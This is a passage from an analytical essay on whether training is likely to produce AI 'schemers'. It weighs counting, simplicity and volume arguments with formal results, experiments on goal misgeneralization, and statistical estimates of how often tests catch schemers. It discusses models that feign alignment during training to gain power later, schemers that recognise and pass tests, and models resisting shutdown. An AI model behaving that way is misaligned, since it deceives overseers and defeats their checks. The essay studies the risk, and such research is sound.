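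The step from function to goal is the least certain. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) offers a formal method for it. The paper treats a model as goal-directed if its behaviour is more probable assuming it pursues some reward function than assuming it is a mere device. To infer which reward function the model pursues, the paper uses Bayes' theorem, which requires a prior distribution over reward functions. That prior is already a measure over goals, so this method cannot derive such a measure from behaviour alone.

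This is a practical problem even for small networks. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin always at the end of the level, and needed further experiments to show that the agents were moving right rather than towards a tall, left-facing wall. They also found that the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that predicts reward had learned different proxies for the coin. A paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained this way still got the coin in 59 per cent of levels with randomly placed coins, and asks whether it was aiming for the coin or collecting it in passing.

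### A parody about overfitting

A network *overfits* if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope construct an argument with the same form as Carlsmith's:

1. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples.
3. So there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalise.
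4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a network that overfits.

The parody's conclusion is false, because trained networks do generalise to new sums in the four-digit addition example, even though the 992 training examples supply only about 14,000 of the 1.4 billion bits needed to specify one function. The parody also implies that wider networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more functions. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better and, with suitable scaling, never worse.

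Networks can represent functions that fail on new examples, because Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained some that do. They "poisoned" these networks by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of examples. In a task with two possible answers, the poisoned networks got less than 53 per cent of new examples right. Ordinary SGD produced a network that got 98.5 per cent right, although some poisoned networks were close to it in parameter space.

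These results exclude any measure that is uniform, or close to uniform, over the functions that fit the training data. But Hubinger replied in the comments that he had never meant to count functions, and that nobody should. His arguments were about programs or parameter settings.

Belrose answered that this makes the argument harder to support. She said that if we count functions, it is at least clear why someone might think there are more schemers, but the claim that more parameter settings lead to scheming is an empirical one that could easily be false. She suggested using the *neural network Gaussian process*, a known mathematical description of very wide random networks that gives an explicit distribution over functions. Hubinger said this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but neither he nor Belrose offered a calculation, and he said it is hard to connect such low-level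 properties to deception.

Carlsmith also replied to the parody that he thinks it would have been reasonable to give overfitting substantial probability before anyone had seen how networks behave, so its rarity does not show that the reasoning was bad. In an extension of his restaurant example, Bob's city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that Bob went golfing last week. Carlsmith doubts that this should much affect our guess about whether Bob ate at one of the 1,000 Chinese restaurants, the 100 Mexican ones or the single Indian one.

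A small calculation suggests that learning Bob golfed should change our estimate of what he ate. Suppose he is equally likely to pick a venue at random or to pick a type of venue at random, and that he uses the same method for leisure and food. Golf has a probability of 9 per cent under the first hypothesis and 33 per cent under the second. Learning that he golfed therefore lowers the probability of the first hypothesis from 50 to 21 per cent, and the probability that he ate Chinese food from 62 to 46 per cent. Carlsmith is right that we would still be foolish to rule out Chinese food. But someone who thinks SGD selects goals in much the same way as it selects functions should trust counts of goals less after seeing how badly counts of functions predict which functions it selects.

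The evidence about overfitting also concerns a different contrast, between networks that do well on new examples of the same kind as their training examples and networks that don't. A schemer does well on those examples too, and differs from an aligned model only where it has a safe chance to gain power. Carlsmith therefore asks what property SGD favours that generalising networks have and schemers lack. The most common answer is simplicity, but some people think simplicity favours schemers.

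### What "simple" explains

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why generalisation is a puzzle for the classical theory of machine learning. The theory guarantees that performance on training data is a good guide to performance on new data if the learning method chooses from a class of models with limited capacity to fit arbitrary data. Modern networks don't meet this condition. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on a set of images with random ones, and standard networks still learned to fit them almost perfectly. The same networks generalised well when trained on the original labels.

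Many researchers conclude that SGD prefers simple models among those that fit perfectly. In linear regression with at least as many features as examples, for instance, SGD provably finds the perfect fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling such a solution "simple" does not explain why it does well on new data. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation. The classical theorems are about the capacity of a class of models, and a class of low capacity can consist entirely of complicated models.

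A "simple" function could be one with small coefficients, a smooth one or one with a short description. Evidence that SGD is biased towards one of these kinds of simplicity is not automatically evidence that it is biased towards another, and none of them is the length of a goal's description. The success of deep learning shows that SGD has strong biases, but anyone using K(g) to describe them still has to show that they concern goals.

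### How much parameter space a behaviour takes up

Researchers have tried to measure these preferences by asking how many parameter settings produce a given behaviour. According to the *volume hypothesis*, networks generalise because the settings that do well on new data take up most of the region that fits the training data. SGD would then need no special bias towards them. In an influential 2021 paper, Mingard and colleagues argued that, under strong assumptions such as infinite width, SGD behaves much like drawing random networks and keeping those that fit the training data.

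Later tests gave conflicting results. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) observe in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the tests used very different amounts of data. In one, with at most 32 training examples, random networks that fit the data generalised worse than networks trained by SGD. In another, with much more data, typical networks that fit the data did about as well as SGD-trained ones or better in many cases.

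Pakman and colleagues tested amounts in between. Their small image classifiers had 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each either +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. They used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many of these networks have each combination of accuracy on training images and on new ones. For their basic network on handwritten digits, they compared the most common accuracy on new images among networks that fit the training images perfectly with the accuracy gradient descent achieved.

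| Training images | Typical network that fits them | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for every network and dataset Pakman and colleagues tried, though it grew again between 300 and 600 for a deeper network on the same digits. Volume therefore predicts more of what training produces as the data increase, but a gap with gradient descent remained at 600 images. They caution that their networks differ from typical modern ones.

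They also summarise 2025 work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that the probability of a random network computing a function falls, at least approximately, exponentially with the function's complexity. That lends some support to weighting functions by r⁻ᴷ. It doesn't tell us the right r for goals, and the value of r decided the comparison between one short goal and four thousand long ones.

For larger networks, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the region around a trained network in which the outputs stay nearly the same. They estimate the probability that random initial parameters would fall in that region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate is 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. They also compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one. The poisoned classifier ended up with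 the smaller region, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but it had the larger region for much of training.

Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample networks exactly in proportion to volume, though they endorse a weaker claim about the relative volumes of whole regions. They also say it is unclear how close their volume estimates are to the truth. Their basic estimator measures how far a region extends in random directions. It usually misses the few directions in which the region is very long, so with high probability its result is too small by millions of orders of magnitude. An improved version samples the long directions more often but still tends to underestimate.

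This level of error would be too large to compare schemers with aligned models. One in 10 to the power of 360 million is about 1.2 billion bits. Carlsmith's imagined lead of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 is a hundred bits, so two such estimates would have to be accurate to about one part in twelve million to detect it. Even then, we would know only the volume around two particular networks, and we would have to add up the volumes around all schemers and all aligned models.

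Scherlis and Belrose hope that such methods will eventually help to detect scheming. They also propose measuring the set of initial parameters that *lead* to a given behaviour after training. This measure would almost exactly match the probability that SGD produces the behaviour, which we need for the shares σ and α in Result 3.

Volume in parameter space would be a poor substitute for the probability that training produces a schemer if the path of training matters a lot. Besides the counting and simplicity arguments, Carlsmith discusses two arguments for scheming that depend on the path. A model might acquire a long-term goal as a by-product of learning its tasks, and start scheming once it understands its situation. Or SGD might turn a model into a schemer because that is the smallest change that gets it the highest reward. In either case, schemers could be common outcomes of training even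 if they took up little of parameter space, and the reverse is possible too.

### Moving the coin

The CoinRun agents also show how a small change to training can redirect a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin appeared in a random place. When it did so in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents were much less likely to run past the coin to the end of the level, and more randomisation reduced this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

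A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* cited the 2 per cent result as evidence against counting arguments. The commenter said that it "fixed the problem", while Langosco and colleagues wrote "greatly improved". An astronomical number of strange goals would have fitted the randomised levels without making the agent seek coins elsewhere, but the agent learned none of them. The commenter concluded that "there are many ways to perform well in training" is the wrong way to reason about networks, but did not conclude that alignment is easy.

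The result is good evidence that a network's inductive biases can largely determine which of the goals that fit its training it learns. But those biases don't always favour the intended goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. Even when the cheese was placed at random within a region around the corner, the agents kept going to the corner until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Either colour or shape would have fitted the training, so the choice reflected the network's bias towards colour.

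The coin experiment also worked by making the wrong goal lose reward. An agent that runs to the end of the level misses many of the coins placed elsewhere, and loses the whole reward each time. With 2 per cent of the coins moved, this could happen on at most 2 per cent of levels, but that was enough to change what agents learned. Moving the coins would not do the same to a schemer, because a schemer that understood the training would collect the coin wherever it was. The CoinRun agents were far too simple to scheme, so their good behaviour is little evidence about models that could.

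The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about the weight of misgeneralised goals compared with intended ones. It would also be evidence about scheming if a model's goal settled before the model could scheme, since varied training might by then have given it the intended goal. Researchers would have to show that the goal settles first in a capable model, which they cannot do by studying CoinRun agents.

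### Whether training disfavours schemers

Some arguments directly compare schemers with other models. Belrose and Pope argue briefly that deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, in which the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve would be hard to implement. They add that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly. A schemer, however, has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it is no longer being watched.

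The second argument is weaker, because a useful aligned model also has to react sharply to small differences, such as the word "not" in an instruction. A schemer's goal also stays the same in and out of training, so it is not clear that a preference for smooth outputs counts against it. The argument about depth is stronger for a model that has to answer in one pass. A model that writes out its reasoning can take many more steps, although developers may then be able to read them.

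Belrose and Pope also suggest that parts of the brain are a better comparison for neural networks than abstract models of reasoning are. The part of a person's brain that handles language, for example, does not pretend to model language while pursuing a hidden aim. This point is fair for systems that only make predictions. But whole people do sometimes behave well in order to gain power, and Carlsmith's argument is about goal-directed models that understand their situation.

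Scheming also takes extra computation, because a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. A *speed prior* gives less weight to programs that take longer to run, so it lowers a schemer's weight by an amount that depends on how steeply weight falls with running time. In Carlsmith's rough example, deciding to game the training takes ten of 10,000 available steps. If weight is inversely proportional to the number of steps used, a schemer that uses 0.1 per cent more steps than an aligned model loses about 0.1 per cent of its weight. If every extra step halves the weight, ten extra steps divide it by 1,024, which would cancel a 1,000-to-1 lead for schemers.

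One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay granted that speed counts against deception but thought the effect might be infinitesimal. The same commenter argued that most of the difficulty of scheming is irrelevant once we assume a powerful AI, because SGD must already have overcome the fact that most random networks can't deceive anyone or plan far ahead. This answers the claim that scheming is improbable because planning is hard to learn, since an aligned model of the same ability has also learned to plan. But a schemer still needs extra computation to use its abilities for scheming. The commenter treated that as a separate question, which remains open because nobody has measured the amount.

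There are several arguments that training might disfavour schemers, but none includes an estimate of how large the effect would be. A measure consistent with what we know about training could therefore include a large penalty for scheming or hardly any.

### Learning from models that already exist

We could avoid some of this theory by counting how often each kind of model appears across many training runs. Any acceptable measure should roughly agree with those frequencies. The counting is difficult because we observe models' behaviour instead of their goals.

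**Result 14.** *Sort the goals into finitely many groups, with two goals in the same group if models with those goals would behave alike in every test so far. Let M contain every measure that gives each group the share of trained models observed to behave in that way. Schemers robustly dominate aligned goals exactly when the groups that contain only scheming goals have a larger total share than the groups that contain any aligned goals.*

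Every measure in M gives schemers at least the first share and aligned goals at most the second, and one measure gives them exactly those shares. That measure puts each group's weight on an aligned goal if the group has one, otherwise on a goal that is neither aligned nor scheming, and on a scheming goal only if the group contains no other kind.

Suppose that, out of 100 models, 90 behave as an aligned model would, 3 do something only a schemer would do, and 7 misbehave in ways that fit either a schemer or a reward seeker. Schemers do not robustly dominate, because there may be as few as 3 of them and as many as 90 aligned models. But if a schemer could imitate the 90 well-behaved models, aligned goals don't robustly dominate either. The probability of scheming could then be anything from 3 to 100 per cent, and the probability of alignment from 0 to 90 per cent.

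Better tests would separate schemers from aligned models and leave fewer mixed groups. But even if a test identified every schemer without error, we would have only a finite sample, so the observed frequency of schemers could differ from the true one. Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* is a family of measures for this situation. Each measure adds s imaginary observations to the real ones, and the family includes every way of dividing them among the possible outcomes that gives each outcome some share. If n of N real models are schemers, the probability that the next one is a schemer ranges from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s).

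With s = 2, a common choice, the range before any observations is 0 to 1. If researchers then examine 20 models and find no schemers, the upper limit falls to 2/22, or about 0.09. After 200 models without a schemer, it is about 0.01. If 3 of the 20 had been schemers, the range would be 3/22 to 5/22, or about 0.14 to 0.23. Learning is possible with this family because s limits how much the imaginary observations can count, just as the limit on the sum of the parameters made it possible to learn from coin flips.

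**Result 15.** *In the imprecise Dirichlet model, schemers robustly dominate aligned goals exactly when the number of schemers observed exceeds the number of aligned models observed by at least s.*

Each measure in the family adds some part of the s imaginary observations to each side. The aligned side's share can be arbitrarily close to s but is always less than s, so it can make up any deficit smaller than s, but not a deficit of s or more. The same holds with the two sides swapped. If tests could reliably show that 15 of 20 models were aligned and none were schemers, aligned goals would robustly dominate for any s up to 15.

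This family does well on the redescription test, which the weight bound failed. Splitting scheming into a hundred varieties, one for paperclips, one for staples and so on, leaves the range for scheming as a whole unchanged, because the varieties still share the same s imaginary observations. The family is also neutrally worded, and its support comes from ordinary learning from samples. The choice of s is somewhat arbitrary, but it matters less as real observations accumulate.

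### Schemers that pass the test

The assumption of an infallible test does a lot of work, though.

**Result 16.** *Suppose that a test never wrongly accuses a model but misses each schemer with some positive probability. If no model fails the test, the imprecise Dirichlet model's upper probability of scheming stays at 1, however many models researchers examine.*

Some members of the family give nearly all the imaginary observations to scheming, so they are almost certain in advance that nearly every model is a schemer. If the test misses half of all schemers, 20 schemers in a row would pass it about once in a million times. Twenty passes in a row are strong evidence against the hypothesis that nearly every model is a schemer, but a member can start with odds of more than a trillion to one in its favour, and there is always another member with still higher odds. The upper probability therefore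 approaches 1.

We could reasonably exclude such extreme members by requiring the initial probability of scheming to be at most 90 per cent. Even an imperfect test would then change the family's range of probabilities. The table gives the upper probability of scheming after 20 models have passed, with s = 2. The lower probability is 0 throughout.

| Share of schemers that the test catches | No limit on the initial probability | Initial probability at most 90% |
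|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 8% |
| 50% | 100% | 17% |
| 10% | 100% | 80% |

The table treats the catch rate as known and each model's test as independent. With real models, researchers would have to estimate the rate without knowing how many schemers the test had missed. A capable schemer might also recognise the test, and then running it on more models would hardly help.

We can't count schemers directly from reports of misbehaviour either, since a model might resist shutdown only to finish its task. We could use such reports as values of n only if we knew that the models had behaved well in training in order to gain power later.

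Even a perfect record of existing models may be a poor guide to future ones. The calculation treats the next model as another draw from the same population, but a future model may understand its situation much better, have longer-term goals or come from a different training method. We could allow for this by counting each earlier model as part of an observation. If each of the 20 counts as a tenth, they total 2 observations, and the upper limit with s = 2 rises from 9 to 50 per cent. Models that could not have schemed, because they did not know they were in training, should perhaps count for nothing.

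Developers also change their methods in response to what they find. If they retrain every model that fails a test and keep only those that pass, none of the remaining models will fail it, whatever the original failure rate. They would need to record the failures and know whether retraining removed the scheming or only taught the model to pass.

They could estimate the catch rate better by training some schemers on purpose, much as Goldstein and colleagues trained poisoned networks, and counting how many a test catches. But a deliberately trained schemer may be easier to catch than one that develops by accident, in which case the estimate would be too high for accidental schemers.

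## Imposing several restrictions at once

Adding a restriction can only remove measures from the admissible family, so two restrictions that each leave a counterexample to robust dominance may leave none when combined. The two restrictions may also contradict each other. We derive the numbered results below from the definitions rather than taking them from the literature on scheming.

### Symmetry conflicts with simplicity

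Full permutation symmetry requires a measure to give equal weight to any two goals that differ only in which outcomes get which values. A measure that strictly favours shorter descriptions gives two such goals equal weight only if their descriptions are the same length. A measure can therefore satisfy both restrictions only if swapping values between outcomes never changes a goal's description length, which is impossible when there are many outcomes.

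*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) proves this for functions, and the proof carries over to goals. Suppose there are 2²⁰ outcomes, about a million, and each goal values exactly one of them. Swapping the values of two outcomes can turn any of these goals into any other. The goal "Bring about the first outcome on the list" has a short description, say 8 bits, however long the list is. But no complete description is the start of another, so at most 2¹⁹ goals can have descriptions of 19 bits or fewer, and at least half of the goals need 20 bits or more. Under weights of 2⁻ᴷ, the 8-bit goal has at least 4,096 times the weight of any goal that needs 20 bits or more.

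The gap can be much larger for goals that rank many outcomes. A goal that assigns steadily rising values to 1,000 outcomes is easy to describe, but nearly all reshufflings of those values take more than 8,500 bits to describe.

We could relax the simplicity requirement so that a longer goal may weigh as much as a shorter one but never more. If symmetry then makes an 8-bit goal and a 20-bit goal equal in weight, every goal of a length in between must have that weight too. Enough overlapping swaps would give all goals equal weight, and if there are infinitely many goals, no measure with a finite total would satisfy both restrictions. Any claim about every measure in an empty family is trivially true, so schemers would robustly dominate aligned goals and aligned goals would also robustly dominate schemers. A proof that relied on both restrictions could therefore be worthless.

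The symmetry and simplicity restrictions conflict because Tarsney uses symmetry to represent ignorance of an agent's goals, while a simplicity weighting represents a belief about what training favours.

Full symmetry is the restriction to give up, since it rules out learning from a trend. Suppose a model prefers 11 coins to 10 and 12 coins to 11. Under any permutation-invariant measure that gives ties no weight, the chance that it prefers 13 coins to 12 is only one in four, because the fourth value is equally likely to fall in any of the four places around the other three. The *no-free-lunch theorems* describe the same problem, showing that under such measures all methods of searching for a function's highest value do equally well on average. As Everitt and colleagues explain, a method that climbs hills would then find the top no faster than one that descends them.

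Igel and Toussaint show in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that even mild assumptions about structure rule out full symmetry. Suppose we allow only goals that never assign their lowest and highest values to neighbouring outcomes. A goal whose value rises by one with each coin, from 0 to 10, meets this condition. If we swap the values of 1 coin and 10 coins, the new goal does not, because no coins is worth 0 and one coin is worth 10.

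They also show that very few sets of functions are closed under swaps. For functions from eight points to two values, their formula gives only 511 closed sets out of about 10⁷⁷ non-empty sets. That is weak evidence by itself, because it counts every set equally, and they acknowledge that the closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice. Their argument about neighbouring outcomes doesn't depend on this count.

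Symmetry under swaps that preserve description length is compatible with simplicity. It gives equal weight to all goals of the same length.

### Swaps cost bits

Symmetry gave schemers a large lead when many swaps sent aligned goals to different scheming goals (Result 4). Under a simplicity weighting, a swapped goal's description may also have to specify the swap.

**Result 17.** *Suppose that several maps send aligned goals to scheming goals without overlap. Suppose also that we can describe the image of any goal by an instruction of t bits, where t depends on the map, followed by the goal's own description. Under weights of 2⁻ᴷ, schemers then weigh at least F times as much as aligned goals, where F is the sum of 2⁻ᵗ over all the maps. But F is always less than 1.*

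An image is at most t bits longer than the original goal, so it has at least 2⁻ᵗ of that goal's weight, and adding up the images gives F. A t-bit instruction begins a share 2⁻ᵗ of all possible inputs, and these shares don't overlap because the machine must be able to detect where each instruction ends. The shares add up to less than 1, because some inputs must be left for goals described without an instruction.

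With 1,024 maps and instructions of equal length, each instruction needs at least 11 bits, so F is at most one half. Schemers may still outweigh aligned goals, because some scheming goals may have short descriptions of their own, but we can't conclude that schemers outweigh aligned goals from the number of swaps alone.

### When goals of the same length can differ in weight

If all goals of the same length have equal weight, schemers robustly dominate when they outnumber aligned goals at every cut-off length (Result 13). But this assumption applies the principle of indifference within each length. Someone could believe that training favours simple goals and still doubt that it treats all 20-bit goals alike.

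**Result 18.** *Let M contain every measure with a finite total that never gives a longer goal more weight than a shorter one and that gives some weight to S or A. Schemers robustly dominate aligned goals exactly when, for every length L at which an aligned goal appears, the scheming goals shorter than L bits outnumber the aligned goals of at most L bits.*

The proof divides a measure into layers again, but a layer can now include only some of the goals at its longest length:

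- Choose any positive weight w and take all the goals that weigh at least w. If the longest of them has L bits, this set includes every goal shorter than L bits.
- In the worst case for schemers, the L-bit goals in the set are exactly the aligned ones. If the condition holds, the set still contains more scheming goals than aligned ones. (If no aligned goal has L bits, we apply the condition to the longest aligned goals in the set. If the set has no aligned goals, schemers can't be behind.)
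- Adding up these sets over all values of w gives the full weight of every goal, so μ(S) > μ(A).
- If the condition fails at some L, we can give weight 1 to every goal shorter than L bits and to every aligned goal of L bits, and 0 to all others. This measure is in M, and schemers don't outweigh aligned goals under it.

Schemers therefore have to outnumber aligned goals a whole length earlier than they would with equal weights.

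| Lengths of the goals | Equal weight within each length | Any weights within each length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 scheming and 1 aligned, all of 8 bits | Schemers dominate | No dominance |
| 3 scheming of 8 bits, 1 aligned of 9 bits | Schemers dominate | Schemers dominate |
| 1 scheming of 8 bits, 5 scheming and 1 aligned of 9 bits | Schemers dominate | No dominance |

In the first row, equal weights put schemers ahead by 3 to 1. If equal weights are not required, a measure can give the aligned goal 97 per cent of the weight and each scheming goal 1 per cent without giving any longer goal more weight than a shorter one. Adding a billion more scheming goals of 8 bits would not guarantee that schemers come out ahead. For them to do so under every such measure, at least two scheming goals must be shorter than every aligned goal, because a single shorter one might only tie.

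One compromise is to limit how much the weights of goals of the same length can differ. In the first row, schemers still dominate if every 8-bit goal has nonzero weight and less than three times the weight of any other 8-bit goal.

### Adding the training record

Conditioning on the training record doesn't change the order of the remaining weights, so Results 13 and 18 still apply if we count only training-compatible goals. Removing a few short goals can then matter more than removing thousands of long ones.

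Suppose that four scheming goals are 8 bits long, one aligned goal is 10 bits long and 5,000 more scheming goals are 12 bits long. Schemers dominate even if goals of the same length can have different weights, because four scheming goals are shorter than the aligned one. If the model's behaviour before it understood its situation rules out three of those four, one scheming goal and one aligned goal remain at 10 bits or fewer. Schemers then no longer dominate, whether or not goals of the same length must have equal weights, although 5,001 scheming goals remain. If that behaviour had ruled out the 5,000 longer goals instead, schemers would still dominate.

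Conditioning also breaks many symmetries. If a swap turns a compatible goal into an incompatible one, conditioning removes all the weight from the second goal but not from the first. A symmetry therefore survives only if its swaps keep compatible goals compatible. For this reason, Krakovna and Kramar use only swaps that leave the rewards of all visited states unchanged.

Swaps between two scheming goals, such as paperclips over all time and staples over all time, are the most likely to remain available under several restrictions. An AI with either goal would behave well in training if scheming would advance that goal, but exchanging the two doesn't help to compare S with A. A useful swap has to turn an aligned goal into a scheming one while preserving both training behaviour and description length.

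Changing "coins during this episode" to "coins over all time" can do this only if the model already understands its situation and the two time horizons take the same number of bits.

### How much lead an uncertain language requires

According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), it is standard to choose an arbitrary universal machine as the reference because of the invariance theorem. Carlsmith is not sure when the theorem's constant matters, but mentions the simplicity argument for scheming as a case where it might. We can calculate the constant's effect on robust dominance.

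If switching to another admissible language changes the length of each goal's description by at most c bits, aligned goals' descriptions can shorten by up to 2c bits relative to those of scheming goals (Result 11). When goals of the same length have equal weights, schemers therefore need a lead of 2c bits, meaning that the scheming goals of at most L − 2c bits must outnumber the aligned goals of at most L bits. Without equal weights, they need a lead of 2c + 1 bits.

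If c is 10, that is a lead of 21 bits. Carlsmith roughly estimates that the advantage is at most about 50 bits. If enough scheming goals led every aligned goal by that much, dominance would hold for c up to 24 bits, or three characters of text.

Someone might defend a small c by adopting what Carlsmith calls *simplicity realism*, the view that simplicity is objective and that different measures all track it imperfectly. He has the impression that different measures often agree, but he doesn't want to assume the view is true.

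### The weakest combination that puts schemers ahead

We can also let training favour short descriptions only roughly, so that a longer goal may sometimes outweigh a shorter one. The weakest combination for which we found robust dominance has four premises:

1. *Fit.* Only training-compatible goals have any weight.
2. *Rough simplicity.* A longer goal never has more than B times the weight of a shorter one.
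3. *Similar languages.* In every admissible language, each goal's length is within c bits of its length in a reference language.
4. *Short schemers.* For every length L at which a compatible aligned goal appears in the reference language, the compatible scheming goals shorter than L − 2c bits are more than B times as numerous as the compatible aligned goals of at most L bits.

**Result 19.** *If M contains only measures that have a finite total, give some weight to S or A and satisfy these premises, schemers robustly dominate aligned goals.*

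The 2c bits in the fourth premise allow for the worst language, so we can treat the language as fixed. If B is 1, Result 18 then gives the conclusion. For a larger B, we change the weights in two ways:

- We raise each aligned goal's weight to the largest weight of any goal at least as long. This can't reduce the aligned total.
- We set each scheming goal's weight to the largest weight of any longer goal. By the second premise, this multiplies the schemers' total by at most B.

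Every layer of the new weights that includes an aligned goal has more than B times as many scheming goals as aligned ones. So if aligned goals have any weight, schemers have more than B times as much weight as they do under the new weights, and therefore more under the original weights. If aligned goals have no weight, schemers have more because the measure gives some weight to S or A.

Suppose B is 4 and c is 5, and that one compatible aligned goal has 30 bits and another 49 have 40 bits. Schemers dominate if at least 5 compatible scheming goals have fewer than 20 bits and at least 201 have fewer than 30 bits.

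### The mirror image

The first three premises don't distinguish schemers from aligned goals. If we swap the two in the fourth, the same proof shows that aligned goals robustly dominate. But aligned goals would then have to outnumber scheming goals at every length where scheming goals appear, which is hard to believe if almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming. The requirement is this strong because rough simplicity allows measures that weight all goals up to some length equally, and those measures give more weight to the larger group.

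Aligned goals have an easier route if weight falls steeply with length. We keep *fit* and *similar languages* and replace the other two premises:

- *Steep simplicity.* Each extra bit divides a goal's weight by at least r, where r is above 1.
- *A short aligned goal.* Some compatible aligned goal is more than 2c bits shorter than every compatible scheming goal. If we count a scheming goal that is d bits longer as 1/rᵈ⁻²ᶜ, the total count is below 1.

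**Result 20.** *If M contains only measures that have a finite total, give some weight to S or A and satisfy these premises, aligned goals robustly dominate schemers.*

If a scheming goal is d bits longer than the short aligned goal in the reference language, it is at least d − 2c bits longer in any admissible language. It therefore has at most 1/rᵈ⁻²ᶜ of the aligned goal's weight, and all the scheming goals together have less weight than the short aligned goal. If the short aligned goal has no weight, neither do any of the scheming goals, so other aligned goals must have some weight.

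We can apply this to the earlier example with one aligned goal of 10 bits and 4,096 scheming goals of 20 bits. The last column gives the steepness at which the two sides could tie, so r has to be above this value.

| Language uncertainty c | Lead schemers would need in Result 19, with B = 1 | Steepness r the aligned goal has to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 bit | 2.3 |
| 1 bit | 3 bits | 2.8 |
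| 2 bits | 5 bits | 4 |
| 3 bits | 7 bits | 8 |
| 4 bits | 9 bits | 64 |
| 5 bits | 11 bits | No r is enough |

Schemers can't meet their requirement in any row, because they start with a 10-bit disadvantage. The aligned goal can meet its requirement, but only if weight falls steeply or the language is nearly fixed.

### Testing the premises

The table applies the four tests to each premise.

| Premise | Helps | Neutral wording | Independent support | Redescription | No false results |
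|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Similar languages | Both | Yes | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Rough simplicity | Schemers | Yes | Partial | No | Mostly |
| Short schemers | Schemers | No | Weak | No | Unknown |
| Steep simplicity | Aligned goals | Yes | Weak | No | Yes |
| A short aligned goal | Aligned goals | No | Weak | No | Unknown |

The fit restriction does best, although a strict version can rule out a model's real goal after a single mistake. The similar-languages restriction has some support if the languages share a world model, but it excludes some harmless redescriptions, such as writing every bit twice.

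The evidence for rough simplicity concerns functions rather than goals. Rough simplicity also implies a weaker form of the doubtful hydrogen prediction. If "maximise hydrogen" is shorter than "collect gold coins" and both are compatible, every measure that satisfies rough simplicity gives the hydrogen goal at least 1/B of the weight it gives the coin goal.

However, it avoids the false prediction in Belrose and Pope's parody. Functions that memorise the training data are numerous but long. They don't outnumber the generalising function at the shortest lengths, so the reasoning behind Result 19 doesn't imply that networks overfit. In Hubinger's example, where the data have a short pattern, steep simplicity correctly favours the generalising function if r is at least 2.

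Redescribing goals creates problems for both sides. As with Result 13, splitting a scheming goal into variants can create dominance where there was none. Under steep simplicity, such a split leaves the goal's total weight unchanged only if r = 2.

In the example with 4,096 scheming goals, neither side robustly dominates if r is 2 and c is at least 1 bit, because the worst language for schemers can cancel their 4-to-1 lead.

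Carlsmith's view that saving parameters gives a goal only a small advantage is also a reason to doubt steep simplicity. If, consistent with that view, each parameter saved made a goal only 1 per cent likelier, and each bit took one parameter, r would be about 1.01. The 4,096 scheming goals would then outweigh the aligned one by about 3,700 to 1. Such weak selection would still be consistent with rough simplicity, but Result 19 could not support schemers in this example, because the aligned goal is the shortest.

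Both combinations therefore depend on which goals have the shortest descriptions, and the premises about description length are the ones that distinguish schemers from aligned goals. Carlsmith thinks schemers can probably have the simpler goals, other things equal, though perhaps only slightly simpler.

How long a description an aligned goal needs depends largely on what the designers intend. "Act in accordance with human values" may need a long one, whereas "get gold coins on the episode" may not. Carlsmith also reports that Hubinger and others suggest the goal of minimising errors in predicting the next token (roughly, the next piece of text) is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. Even if that is right, descriptions of equal length do not satisfy either premise.
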